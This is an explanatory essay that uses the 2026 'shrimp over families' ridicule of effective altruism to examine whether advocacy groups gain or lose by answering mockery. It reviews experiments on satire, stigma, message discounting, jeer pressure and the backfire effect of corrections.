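# Does answering ridicule help or hurt advocacy groups?

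## Ridicule, the ways of answering it, and how to tell whether an answer helped

Advocacy groups are organizations and movements that try to change laws, habits or public opinion. Opponents and comedians ridicule many of them, and the groups must then decide whether to reply. Some advisers say that staying silent amounts to conceding the charge, while others say that replying spreads it.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways of doing the most good, faced that choice in September 2026. It supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo began circulating inside the White House that month. In it, a political adviser to President Trump who does not work for the White House wrote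 that EA prioritizes "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

If effective altruists kept quiet, "shrimp over families" might be the only thing many Americans ever heard about them, but answering would keep attention on shrimp. They also couldn't simply call the line false, because some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare and have argued at length that shrimp may be conscious.

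### Ridicule and its neighbors

Ridicule is the public treatment of a person or group as laughable, whether or not the mocker makes any claim. Cramer (2024), in *‘Wasp porn’*, interviewed a scientist who took a joke about her research as friendly when colleagues told it in the lab, but as ridicule when reporters repeated it in the news. Cramer builds on Michael Billig, a social psychologist who argued that ridicule requires an audience of onlookers. If that is right, much of what an advocacy group has to fear from ridicule is its effect on onlookers, so a reply has to work on them too.

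Sociologist Myra Marx Ferree's *Soft Repression* (2004) groups ridicule with stigma and silencing as non-violent ways people outside government hold a movement down. Its examples come from women's movements. The mockery of EA in autumn 2026 fits the term "soft repression" imperfectly, since part of it came from the government. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes that part as an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

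"Shrimp over families" is a caricature, a picture of a group that exaggerates some traits and omits others. A caricature is usually partly true, because people have to recognize the group in it. The effective altruism movement does work on shrimp welfare, but the adviser left out most of its other work. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years drawn much more of the movement's money than AI has.

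The word "over" is misleading because it could mean that effective altruists spend more on shrimp than on people, that they would save a shrimp before a child, or only that they spend anything on shrimp while families need help. The first reading is false and the last is true, but people can laugh without deciding which one is meant.

In May 2025, *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news program, ran a segment on the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp when they die. The correspondent Ronny Chieng asked its founder, Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, whether the shrimp would still die once his work was done. Zorrilla said they would, but less painfully, and Chieng asked him how he had made this "even stupider".

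Zorrilla seems to have had little to rebut, because Chieng had the facts right. In a thread on the movement's online forum, *The Daily Show did a segment on EA and shrimp welfare*, one commenter found an argument in the punchline (why pay to spare an animal pain if it dies anyway?) and pressed Zorrilla to answer it. But the commenter had to build that argument out of a rhetorical question, and most viewers presumably just laughed. Hooria Jazaieri, who studies the effects of satire at Santa Clara University, made a similar distinction for the broadcaster DW between criticism, which targets specific actions or statements, and satire, which distorts the whole person into a caricature.

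A mocker who uses a stereotype draws on a belief people already hold about what a whole kind of person is like. Erwin's opinion piece *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* likened effective altruists to "the hippies who thought we could get along with the Soviets". Readers who have never heard of effective altruism already have an opinion of hippies, so they can understand the comparison where a caricature of effective altruism would puzzle them.

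A factual accusation is a specific claim about conduct that evidence can confirm or refute, and it doesn't have to be funny. For example, in November 2025 the Washington Examiner stated in the headline of an investigation that a nonprofit with links to EA had placed fellows in key government offices. Evidence could show whether the fellows worked in those offices.

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whether or not the speaker believes it. If Trump's adviser had written that effective altruists spend more on shrimp than on people, that would have been misinformation. According to figures cited in the philosopher Peter Singer's defense of the movement, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), donors who follow GiveWell, a charity evaluator central to the movement, have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 human lives.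 But "shrimp over families" is much harder to check because it gives no amount of money or number of lives.

### Ten replies

A rebuttal is a public reply that disputes the content of a charge, and it is only one kind of answer. The table lists the main options, each with a real or hypothetical example from the shrimp case.

| Reply | What it involves | In the shrimp case |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Saying nothing in public | Effective altruists let the memo pass |
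| Flat denial | Calling the charge untrue, without evidence | "We have never put shrimp first" |
| Factual rebuttal | Disputing the charge with evidence | Singer's figures on lives saved |
| Explanation or disclosure | Granting the true part, then giving reasons or opening the books | A funder publishes what it spends on shrimp, and why |
| Reform | Changing the conduct behind the charge | The funder drops its shrimp grants |
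| Joke | Meeting humor with humor | A charity posts a portrait of a shrimp family |
| Adopting the label | Taking the insult as one's own name | Donors start calling themselves Shrimp People |
| Counterattack | Turning to the mocker's own failings | Singer's attack on the administration's cuts to foreign aid |
| Legal threat | Demanding a retraction on pain of a lawsuit | A lawyer writes to the memo's author |
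| Defense by outsiders | Leaving the answer to people who do not belong to the group | A senator with no ties to EA calls the line unfair |

Strategic silence is a deliberate decision not to answer a charge, so as not to spread it. Other groups keep quiet because they are scared. Devex's *NGOs say they're under attack from Trump* describes many American nonprofits, especially those that rely on federal money, as afraid that speaking up would make them targets. Silence is hard to study because an outside observer usually can't tell which of these reasons explains it.

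Real replies also tend to combine several approaches. Singer attacked Trump's approval ratings, then quoted a version of the shrimp line to reject it, gave his figures, and retold his argument about a drowning child. Even if a study found that the essay had changed readers' minds, it would be unclear which part had done so. Robinson's reply was closer to pure explanation. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he said, and he treated the new scrutiny as a chance to be more open.

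### Who is listening, and what can change

The same reply reaches supporters, mockers, bystanders, journalists and officials, who want different things from it. Supporters may want to see someone stand up for them. Mockers will seldom change their minds, though they may welcome fresh material. Bystanders see the mockery but are neither supporters nor committed opponents, and for EA that could be almost everyone. Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Judging by the explanations people gave, only 1–2% knew what EA was. The attacks of 2026 have probably raised that number, but a widely read reply would still reach many people who had never heard the shrimp charge.

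Journalists help decide how far a charge spreads. The memo was an internal document until Curi and Caputo obtained it and printed the shrimp line on September 24. Singer repeated the line to his own readers on October 20, and by November 9 a report from the news agency AFP had carried it to the website of eNCA, a South African news channel. Amplification occurs when a reply or a news report takes a charge to people who had not met it, and here reporters did at least as much of it as the target's defenders. Curi and Caputo wrote that the adviser drafted the memo with Trump in mind. The audience that mattered most may therefore have been Trump alone, and he probably does not read Singer's newsletter.

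"Did the reply help?" can mean four things. Do fewer people believe the charge? Do people think better of the group? Have more people heard of the group, or of the charge? Does the cause advance, in laws, money or (in this case) less painful deaths for shrimp? A reply can easily improve one of these outcomes without improving the others, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a group sends a rebuttal to 10,000 people. Of these, 1,000 have already heard the charge, and 500 of them believe it. The rebuttal persuades 200 of the believers to drop it. The other 9,000 had never heard the charge, but 3 in every 100 of them skim the message and remember the claim about shrimp but not the denial, which creates 270 new believers. Belief has fallen from 50% to 30% among people who had already heard the charge, which looks like a success, but the total number of believers has risen from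 500 to 570. The same message may also have improved the group's reputation, because most of the 9,000 have now read something about malaria nets. When Rethink Priorities showed a short, neutral description of EA to people who had not heard of it, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real readers misremember at anything like 3 in 100.

Similarly, a group that jokes back to get noticed might lose trust. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) tested gentle and harsh satire against a control condition, using audio clips of a scientist talking about renewable energy. The 723 respondents found the satirical scientist more aggressive, and the more aggression they perceived, the less they trusted the scientist. The scientist was not answering mockery, so the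 result applies only loosely to groups that are.

The *Daily Show* segment shows how little of this anyone usually measures. Attention plainly rose. One forum commenter counted 418,000 views on YouTube and guessed that the video had multiplied exposure to shrimp welfare there by between 3 and 15. Another predicted that viewers would not believe the charity was real. Zorrilla, who had hoped mainly for an opening with American retailers, did not yet know whether donations had gone up.

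### The comparison that answers the question

To learn whether a reply helped, a researcher needs to compare people who saw the attack and the reply with people who saw only the attack. A third group, who saw neither, shows how much harm the attack did. The researcher has to assign people to these groups at random. Otherwise, the people who saw the reply might, for example, be those who already liked the organization enough to follow its newsletter.

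Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people rate the group on a scale from 1 to 7. People who saw nothing give it 5.0, people who saw only the attack give it 4.2, and people who saw both the attack and the reply give it 4.6. The attack lowered the rating by 0.8 points, and the reply restored 0.4, or half the loss. Replying helped, because silence would have left the rating at 4.2. But staff who compare the 5.0 before the attack with the 4.6 after the reply may well conclude, wrongly, that they should have kept quiet. They would be right if the people who saw both had given the group 4.0.

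Experiments on mockery often measure the effect of an attack without testing a reply. In a study described in Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025), Jazaieri and Derek Rucker showed nearly 300 people a photo of the soccer manager José Mourinho, either alone, with a headline criticizing his record of losing jobs, or with a headline making fun of it. People who saw the satirical headline rated his reputation lowest. This is good evidence about the effect of an attack, but it doesn't show whether answering would help, because the experiment didn't include a reply from Mourinho.

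Even the full comparison covers only people who have already seen the attack. To learn how a reply affects people who have not, like the 9,000 in the earlier example, a researcher would need a fourth group who see only the reply. And because the experimenter decides who sees what, no such study can measure how far a reply would spread on its own, or whether a law passes ten years later.

Those last two outcomes can be seen only in history, so people who give advice on ridicule like to tell stories about movements that were mocked, answered in a certain way, and won. But nobody can rerun the story without the answer, and public opinion changes for many reasons. Between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, Rethink Priorities found a small drop in how warmly Americans new to EA responded to its description, most notably among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. This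 was more than a year before the memo. If the memo had come out between the two surveys, almost anyone would have blamed it for the drop, and if effective altruists had replied, someone would have blamed the reply.

Good news is just as hard to interpret. Robinson said "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at a New York conference a few weeks after the memo. His openness may have helped, but the movement may also have still been recovering from the 2022 scandal, when the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed, or a run of alarming news about AI may have made more people curious.

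The timing of mockery also makes it hard to tell whether an answer helped. A writer for The Persistent, a women's journalism site, argued that politicians use ridicule particularly when a group they find threatening begins to organize effectively. If so, many ridiculed groups are already growing, and some will keep growing however they respond. The groups that reply may also be the ones with the staff and money to do it, which would help them anyway.

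Histories can also mislead because they may leave out movements that failed. Suppose opponents mocked 100 movements, and 60 answered while 40 stayed silent. If answering made no difference and one in five survived either way, a historian who studies only the 20 survivors finds 12 that answered. The historian may then write that most successful movements stood up to ridicule, without counting the 48 that answered and died. The silent survivors may drop out too, because a movement that never replied left no pamphlets or angry letters showing that it was mocked. This would make answering look more effective than it was. The bias could run the other way if a movement's admirers prefer to remember it as too dignified to respond.

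Case histories can still refute sweeping claims, since one movement that won after decades of jokes shows that ridicule does not always defeat a cause. Dated memos, articles and replies can also show who passed an accusation to whom. But determining a reply's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it.

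## What ridicule does to a group that does not answer

In most experiments on ridicule, the targets never reply, so the results are a reasonable guide to the harm a group suffers when it does not answer. The experiments measure several kinds of harm, some of which would not show up in a poll about what people think of the group.

### Ridicule, stigma and silencing

Scholars of repression have mostly studied governments that use violence, harassment and surveillance against protesters. Marx Ferree also counted ridicule, stigma and silencing as repression, because women's movements challenge people outside government as well, and those people mostly fight back without violence.

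Jämte and Ellefsen, in *The Consequences of Soft Repression*, describe stigma as an attack on a whole group's identity, meant to lower its public standing and keep people from joining. Silencing keeps activists and their ideas out of public debate. In practice, both overlap with ridicule. Suppose a columnist jokes that feminists never wash. If a reader who wants equal pay then avoids calling herself a feminist, the joke has helped to create a stigma. If editors stop quoting feminists because nobody takes them seriously any more, the editors are silencing them.

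Anyone can ridicule a group, but silencing it takes some control over who gets heard. This may be why Marx Ferree's account of civil society includes the routines of the news media. Opposing movements also try to stigmatize each other, and governments try to stigmatize movements too.

Jämte and Ellefsen studied four radical left-wing groups that Swedish authorities had publicly labeled "violence-affirming extremists". Violence made up more than half of all protest actions between 1997 and 2016 in two of the groups, but 1% or less in the other two. Activists said in interviews that the label made them police their own behavior. It seemed to do the most damage to groups that organized openly and welcomed newcomers, while the most militant groups sometimes carried on as before. This is only indirect evidence about ridicule, because it relies on the activists' own accounts and the label was not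 meant as a joke. It may still be relevant because most advocacy groups organize openly and depend on newcomers, who can easily stay away.

### What satire does to a reputation

The experiment with José Mourinho's photo was one of a series by Jazaieri and Rucker. They began with 40 YouTube videos, some satirical and some directly critical, about 20 well-known men. For the football player Tom Brady, whom critics accused of having game balls deflated, they used a *Saturday Night Live* sketch and a press conference about the same affair. Each of 1,311 people watched one video, then rated how critical it was and how good the man's reputation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Viewers found the two kinds equally critical, but those who watched satire rated the men's reputations "slightly worse" (Young, 2025, *Satire “sharpens the blade” of criticism*).

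A comedy sketch differs from a press conference in much more than its humor, so the later experiments showed everyone the same photo and changed only the headline. Kellogg Insight reports that satire again did the most harm to its target, both when the target was a female celebrity and when the researchers invented someone. The invented person is the most useful case for a little-known advocacy group, because the participants had no earlier opinion of him.

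Young's "slightly" refers to the difference between satire and direct criticism, but a group deciding whether to stay silent needs to know the difference between satire and no attack. That difference must be larger, because direct criticism also lowered the ratings. The experiments therefore suggest that an unanswered joke does some harm, but they give no reason to think that a single joke ruins anyone.

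Jazaieri and Rucker think satire does extra harm because it dehumanizes its target, leading the audience to see the target as having less of a mind. They asked 185 people whether Mourinho could act with intention, think in complex ways and feel emotions. Those who had seen the satirical headline rated him lower on these abilities than those who had seen the critical one, and people who rated him lower also tended to have a worse view of his reputation.

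The researchers also ran more than 10,000 YouTube comments through a program that counts words associated with human qualities, and found fewer such words under the satirical videos. The measure is crude. One comment under a critical video of Jeff Bezos scored 2.7%, although its writer mostly called other commenters "idiot trolls". Another comment, which likened Bezos to Satan under a satirical video, scored zero.

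The questionnaire also has a weakness, because people who have just come to dislike a man may rate him poorly on any question. Jazaieri and Rucker got better evidence by trying to change how human the target seemed. They showed 477 people either a satirical or a critical clip about Kevin Burns, a former head of the e-cigarette company Juul. Some then imagined an outdoor scene, and the rest imagined a relaxed, pleasant interaction with Burns. Satire hurt Burns's reputation more than criticism did among those who imagined the scene, but not among those who imagined meeting him. In a second version, about a different celebrity, viewers of satire who imagined a pleasant meeting rated him both more human and more reputable.

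The only remedy these experiments tested was having people imagine a friendly conversation with the person being mocked. A charity can't ask everyone who watched *The Daily Show* to do that with its founder. The exercise also only made satire no worse than direct criticism, which still does harm. A friendly interview with the founder might work in a similar way, but the experiments didn't include one.

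### Mocking a person and mocking a group

All of these targets were individuals, and some evidence suggests that groups are harder to hurt. In *Is It You or Is It Me?*, Janes and Olson describe experiments from 1999 in which Olson and two colleagues exposed people to jokes disparaging men or lawyers. Others got jokes that disparaged nobody, serious disparagement, or nothing. The disparaging jokes did not change attitudes toward either group or make people apply the stereotypes more. Earlier studies of political comedy also suggest that groups are harder to hurt. According to Kellogg Insight, Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin, the 2008 vice-presidential candidate, lowered approval of Palin, but people who watched political comedy thought better of Congress than people who watched ordinary political news.

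Perhaps an audience can stop seeing Palin as fully human, while few people ever thought of Congress as having feelings. If so, a group with one famous founder is more vulnerable to ridicule than a group with no public face. But lawyers and men have two advantages that a small charity lacks. They have high status, and nearly everyone already has an opinion about them, as the researchers acknowledged about lawyers.

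Telling a joke may also change a person's opinion more than hearing one. In another experiment by members of the same team, participants recited jokes about people from Newfoundland, a Canadian province whose residents are the butt of many jokes. They then expressed more negative stereotypes of Newfoundlanders than people who had recited harmless jokes. They may have inferred from telling the jokes that they didn't think much of Newfoundlanders, or adjusted their opinion to fit what they had just said. Someone who repeats "shrimp over families" may therefore change his own opinion of the group more than his listeners' opinions.

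Humor can also encourage people who are already hostile. Ford and colleagues found that men with strongly sexist attitudes thought others were more tolerant of sexism after hearing sexist jokes, but not after hearing serious sexist statements. A poll might show no change in the public's average opinion of a group while its enemies were becoming bolder.

### "It's just a joke"

Psychologists use the term "message discounting" for deciding that a joke doesn't count as a serious claim, which people often do. Nabi and colleagues (2007) had 212 undergraduates read monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found them funnier paid closer attention and argued back less in their heads, but they also discounted the message more. In a second study, 204 students read versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. At first, the comic version was no more persuasive than a serious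 one.

In a meta-analysis of many experiments, Burgers and Brugman also found that satirical news has only modest persuasive effects. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether jokes that belittle politicians change attitudes at all, according to *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians*.

A harsh tone may also make the joker somewhat less credible. Adetola's *Satire in Science Communication* describes an experiment by Freiling and colleagues in which nearly 800 people heard clips about geothermal energy. Harsh satire made listeners more skeptical of the message, while gentle satire neither helped nor hurt. The speaker was a scientist, though, and audiences probably expect scientists to be more serious than comedians.

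These results don't contradict Jazaieri and Rucker's, because people can discount a claim and still think less of its target. Someone who hears "shrimp over families" may not believe that effective altruists would let a child die to save a shrimp. She may still see them as odd people with odd priorities, an impression that contains no factual claim for her to reject. A survey would then show that opinion of the group had fallen while belief in the charge had not changed.

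Discounting can also wear off. A week after Nabi and colleagues' second study, the comic message had become more persuasive, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget the reason for ignoring a message sooner than they forget the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joke lowers someone's opinion of a group by 6 points, but the thought that it was only a joke restores 5, leaving her opinion 1 point lower that day. A week later, half of the joke's effect remains (3 points) but only a fifth of the correction (1 point), so her opinion is 2 points below where it started, although she has heard nothing new. Staff who measured the damage on the first day would have underestimated it. But Nabi and colleagues' result comes from one experiment with students, and Jazaieri and Rucker took their ratings soon after the satire, so it isn't clear how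 long the harm to a reputation usually lasts.

A joke also protects the person who makes it. Janes and Olson point out that a target who hits back at a joke, unlike one who hits back at an insult, risks looking like a poor sport. This may be partly why so many groups stay silent.

### What bystanders do

Ridicule can change how people behave even if it doesn't change their opinion of the group. Janes and Olson tested this in two experiments on "jeer pressure", published in 2000. In the first, each group watched eight minutes of a stand-up comedian who mocked another man, made the same jokes about himself, or told jokes with no target. The viewers then rated cartoons on a sheet that showed ratings supposedly given by previous participants. The researchers had invented these ratings and given the funniest cartoons the lowest scores. People who had watched the comedian mock someone else stuck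 closer to the false ratings than people in the other two groups.

Viewers of the jokes about another man also became more afraid of failing. In a ring-toss game, people who fear failure tend to stand either very close to the peg, where they can hardly miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing. These viewers did this more than the others, who mostly chose a moderate distance.

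In their second experiment, Janes and Olson used a lesson on changing a bicycle tire in which an assistant mocked the instructor's mistakes, and they found the same two effects. Viewers who had seen the mockery were also quicker to recognize words about rejection, such as "humiliated", on a screen. Thoughts of rejection, as measured by this speed, accounted statistically for the fear of failure but not for the conformity. The researchers suggested that people conformed simply because they did not want to stand out.

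Nobody in these videos could have mocked the viewers. A bystander who hears colleagues laughing about shrimp is in a worse position, because they could mock her next. She might privately admire the Shrimp Welfare Project and still decide not to mention at work that she donates to it. Bystanders may also become less willing to object. In *No laughing matter* (Hammoudi, 2025), Paul Lewis, who studies American humor at Boston College, said that a funny bully can meet less opposition from people who would normally speak up. However, rating cartoons is very different from deciding whether to donate or sign a petition, and Janes and Olson did not test whether jeer pressure affects those decisions.

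Bashir and colleagues (2013) asked 228 Americans to describe typical activists. Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?* reports that the answers were "overwhelmingly negative". Participants often described feminists as "man-hating" and "unhygienic", and environmentalists as "tree-huggers" and "hippies". In another study, 62 undergraduates were less interested in befriending activists who staged protest rallies than those who raised money or organized social events.

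The researchers then gave 140 Americans the same article about climate change and the need to live more sustainably. One third read that its author held rallies outside chemical research laboratories, another third that he organized social events to raise money for environmental groups, and the rest learned nothing about any activism. Readers who thought the rally organizer had written the article were less motivated to recycle or make other green changes, and they did not want to associate with him. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, reports that undergraduates reacted in much the same way to an article about women's rights. They expressed less intention to support feminist causes if the author was a "typical" feminist, and this was linked to seeing her as militant and eccentric.

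Opponents who caricature a group as militant or eccentric might therefore reduce support for its cause, even among people who accept its arguments. But Bashir and colleagues did not show participants a caricature. Their "typical" activists also used different tactics from the others, so participants could have disliked the protests outside laboratories without holding any stereotype of environmentalists. The researchers also measured intentions rather than behavior, and many people who intend to recycle more never do.

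Other researchers have found kinder views of activists. In *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental activists*, a University of Kansas thesis by Corral, participants held generally positive stereotypes of both groups. In a Canadian thesis summarized by the University of Victoria, people rated environmentalists as moderately warm and competent, but low in status. So a group can't assume that the public already dislikes people like its members. It may have a good image to lose, which would make ridicule matter more, or it may have enough goodwill to withstand it.

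### Does mockery mean a movement is winning?

Activists often take comfort in a saying, doubtfully attributed to Gandhi, that opponents first ignore you, then laugh at you, then fight you, and then you win. If this were right, ridicule would be a sign of progress, and a group could easily choose not to answer it.

Mockery would be a sign of victory only if opponents mocked winning movements much more often than losing ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 movements will eventually win, and that opponents mock 9 of those 10. If they also mock 60 of the 90 that will lose, then 9 of the 69 mocked movements will win, or 13%, which is hardly better than the 10% chance that any movement had to begin with. If opponents mocked only 9 of the 90 losers, a mocked movement would have a 50% chance. Mockery is therefore a useful sign only if people leave most hopeless causes alone, and they don't seem to, given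 that they have mocked believers in a flat Earth for generations.

No study seems to have followed mocked and unmocked movements to compare how often they won. There is some support for the weaker claim that mockery shows a movement has become worth opposing. Smithey and Kurtz use the term "smart repression" for methods that authorities choose because heavy-handed ones could cause outrage and undermine their legitimacy. A government that turns from arrests to jokes may have noticed that the arrests were winning its opponents sympathy. But it has then switched to a method it expects to work better, which is not clearly good for the movement. Comedians may also mock a movement because they need material, without having considered its prospects.

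A group can also be mocked and grow at the same time because publicity can lead to both. In September 1968, feminists protested at the Miss America pageant and unfurled a banner on live national television. One of them, Carol Hanisch, said that millions of Americans now knew there was a women's liberation struggle. Waging Nonviolence's *When women revolted* describes the next two years as the period when the movement became widely known. The same protest gave rise to the caricature of feminists as bra-burners. The publicity could have produced both the jokes and the growth, so their appearing together doesn't show that the jokes helped the movement or were a sign of its success. Scandals bring publicity too, so jokes can also multiply while a movement is shrinking.

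Members of a mocked group cannot easily tell whether ridicule is strengthening or weakening it. If ridicule drives away newcomers and casual supporters first, the people who still come to meetings will be the most committed, and they may feel more united even as the group shrinks.

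## Does refuting a false picture strengthen it?

One well-known argument for ignoring ridicule is that refuting a false claim makes people believe it more, which psychologists call the backfire effect. A correction backfires if it leaves people more convinced of the claim than they were before, or than similar people who never saw the correction. If people ignore the correction, or forget it within a week, it has failed without backfiring. A failed correction wastes some of the group's time and money, but one that backfires also strengthens the belief the group wanted to correct.

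### Two ways a correction could backfire

The worldview backfire effect is supposed to begin with a threat to something a person cares about, such as his politics. A man who sees effective altruists as his party's enemies might have heard that they spend more on shrimp than on people.

1. He reads a correction that gives the real figures.
2. The correction threatens his view of his opponents, so he thinks up arguments against it.
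3. These arguments leave him with more reasons to believe the charge than he had before.
4. He believes it more strongly.

The familiarity backfire effect could happen to someone with no stake in the matter. Suppose a woman has never heard the charge.

1. She reads a denial: "Effective altruists do not spend more on shrimp than on people."
2. The denial introduces her to the idea that they might.
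3. A week later she has forgotten the denial, but the idea still sounds familiar.
4. Familiar statements tend to feel true, so she believes the charge.

People are more likely to believe a claim if they have encountered it before without a correction. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) describe this "illusory truth effect" as robust in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*. It doesn't follow that a claim gains as much from repetition when a correction comes with it.

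### How the idea became famous

The best-known evidence comes from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In the fall of 2005, they gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. His words could suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. Some students read a version that also described an official report documenting that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed the weapons and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

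Among conservatives, 64% of those who had read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 32% of those who had not. Among everyone else, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it. But the study included only 33 conservatives, so about four students account for the doubling.

Nyhan and Reifler thought that the conservatives had argued against the correction in their heads. They pointed out that conservatives who simply distrusted the press should have ignored the correction rather than moved in the opposite direction. This is reasonable, but they inferred the arguing from the ratings rather than observing it.

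Nyhan and Reifler ran the experiment again in the spring of 2006 with 197 students, a simpler article and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The result was the same whether the article carried the name of the *New York Times* or Fox News. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that Republicans might have stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war, or that the new wording was less ambiguous. The correction did backfire among conservatives who rated Iraq the country's most important problem, but they were a small part of an already small group.

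The evidence for familiarity backfire was weaker still. It came mainly from an unpublished 2007 manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. People read a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who had not seen the flyer. Other researchers concluded that a correction should avoid repeating the false claim, and this advice appeared in handbooks for journalists and educators.

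The press then made the findings sound more general than they were. TIME's *Why Misinformation Sticks and Corrections Can Backfire* (2012) is a typical headline. ABC News told its audience that people ignore or twist unwelcome facts. Nyhan later objected, in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), that only two of his and Reifler's five experiments had shown a backfire effect.

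### What larger studies found

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 polarized issues, chosen because a backfire seemed most likely there, and found none. In an early version of the work, they covered 36 issues and found one backfire, on Iraq's weapons, but Poynter (2016) reported that it disappeared when the researchers used simpler wording.

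This undermines the second step of the worldview chain. Flynn and Li, who summarized the study for the Institute for Public Relations, wrote that most people tend to avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. If so, a typical opponent of effective altruism who reads the real figures will not argue against them. He may accept them and still dislike effective altruists for other reasons.

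Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer suggested that regression to the mean could explain the backfires that other studies had reported. Suppose a woman's belief in a claim is about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but her answers vary by a point or two from day to day. If she answers 1 before a correction and 3 afterward, her belief seems to have risen by 2 points although it never changed. Researchers who look only at people with low first answers will find many such cases, even if the correction did nothing. The problem is worse when a study relies on a single question, because one answer is an unreliable measure of a belief. In the studies that Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions.

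*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), by Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, tested whether corrections seem to backfire because belief ratings are unreliable. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. Some read corrections after their first ratings, and the rest did not. No claim backfired more among people who had read its correction than among people who had not. Claims with less stable ratings seemed to backfire more (the correlations between stability and backfire were −0.61 and −0.73). How important people considered a claim did not predict backfire, although it should have if corrections backfire by threatening people's worldviews.

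The evidence also failed to support the familiarity explanation. When Cameron and colleagues tested the flu flyer in 2013, every format they tried reduced misconceptions a week later. The flyer that repeated the myths reduced them most, and a facts-only version reduced them least. Repeating a false claim next to its correction may help people notice that the two conflict.

This still left open the case that should worry a little-known group most, in which people first learn of the charge from the correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested it in three experiments with 1,718 people in total, using claims that almost nobody had heard. Some participants saw a false claim only in a post by a fictional fact-checking group, which repeated the claim and tagged it "FALSE" without explanation. A week later, they rated their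 agreement with statements that would make sense if the claim were true. The table compares their average agreement, from 0 to 10, with that of people who had never seen the claim.

| Experiment | Never saw the claim | Saw only the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, with an easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, with a hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire. The second repeated it with more people and found none. In the third, the correction either reduced belief or made no difference. Across all three, the ratings were about nine times more likely if corrections did not backfire than if they did. So although a correction makes the claim more familiar, this usually doesn't seem to be enough to leave people more convinced than if they had never heard it.

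This should reassure a group that fears creating believers among people who had never heard the charge. Whether it should want to draw their attention to the charge at all is a separate question from whether they would believe it. But the corrections wore off quickly. In the second experiment, people who answered right after seeing the correction averaged 3.65, well below the 5.01 of people who had never seen the claim, but a week later the difference had disappeared.

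The fact-checkers in these experiments also had no stake in the claims, unlike an advocacy group defending itself. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, found little sign of backfire when people saw a correction without the original claim. The possible exception, for which the evidence is mixed, was a correction that readers had reason to distrust because it looked self-serving. A shrimp charity's statement that "we have never put shrimp first" would fall under this exception.

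*The Debunking Handbook 2020* changed the handbook's earlier advice. An extract on the website Skeptical Science tells readers not to hold back corrections for fear of backfire, which it says occurs only occasionally. Nyhan reached a similar conclusion about his own finding. In his 2021 review, he wrote that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and he attributed the survival of false beliefs to other causes.

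One reason false beliefs persist is that the effect of a correction fades while politicians go on repeating the claim. In April 2011, President Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to refute the rumor that he was born outside the United States. The share of Americans who said he was born in the country then rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues link such relapses to forgetting in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2022). Corrections also fail to reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

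### What stays after a correction

A correction can work without removing all the harm. In a standard demonstration that TIME described, people read a made-up report that blamed a warehouse fire on carelessly stored gas cylinders and oil paints, then read that this was wrong. Afterward, only about half of them said the first report was mistaken. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Even some people who accept a correction keep using the false claim when they reason about what happened, perhaps because the correction leaves the fire without a cause. Nyhan cites experiments in which corrections that supplied a different cause made beliefs more accurate.

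Attitudes can be harder to correct than beliefs. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) ran three experiments in which people read a negative political claim, followed by a correction that discredited it. People stopped believing the claim, but it still affected their attitudes, even when the correction came immediately. Some of these "echoes" seem to be automatic, while others involve deliberate thought, as when someone reasons that a politician who attracts such an accusation has probably done something wrong.

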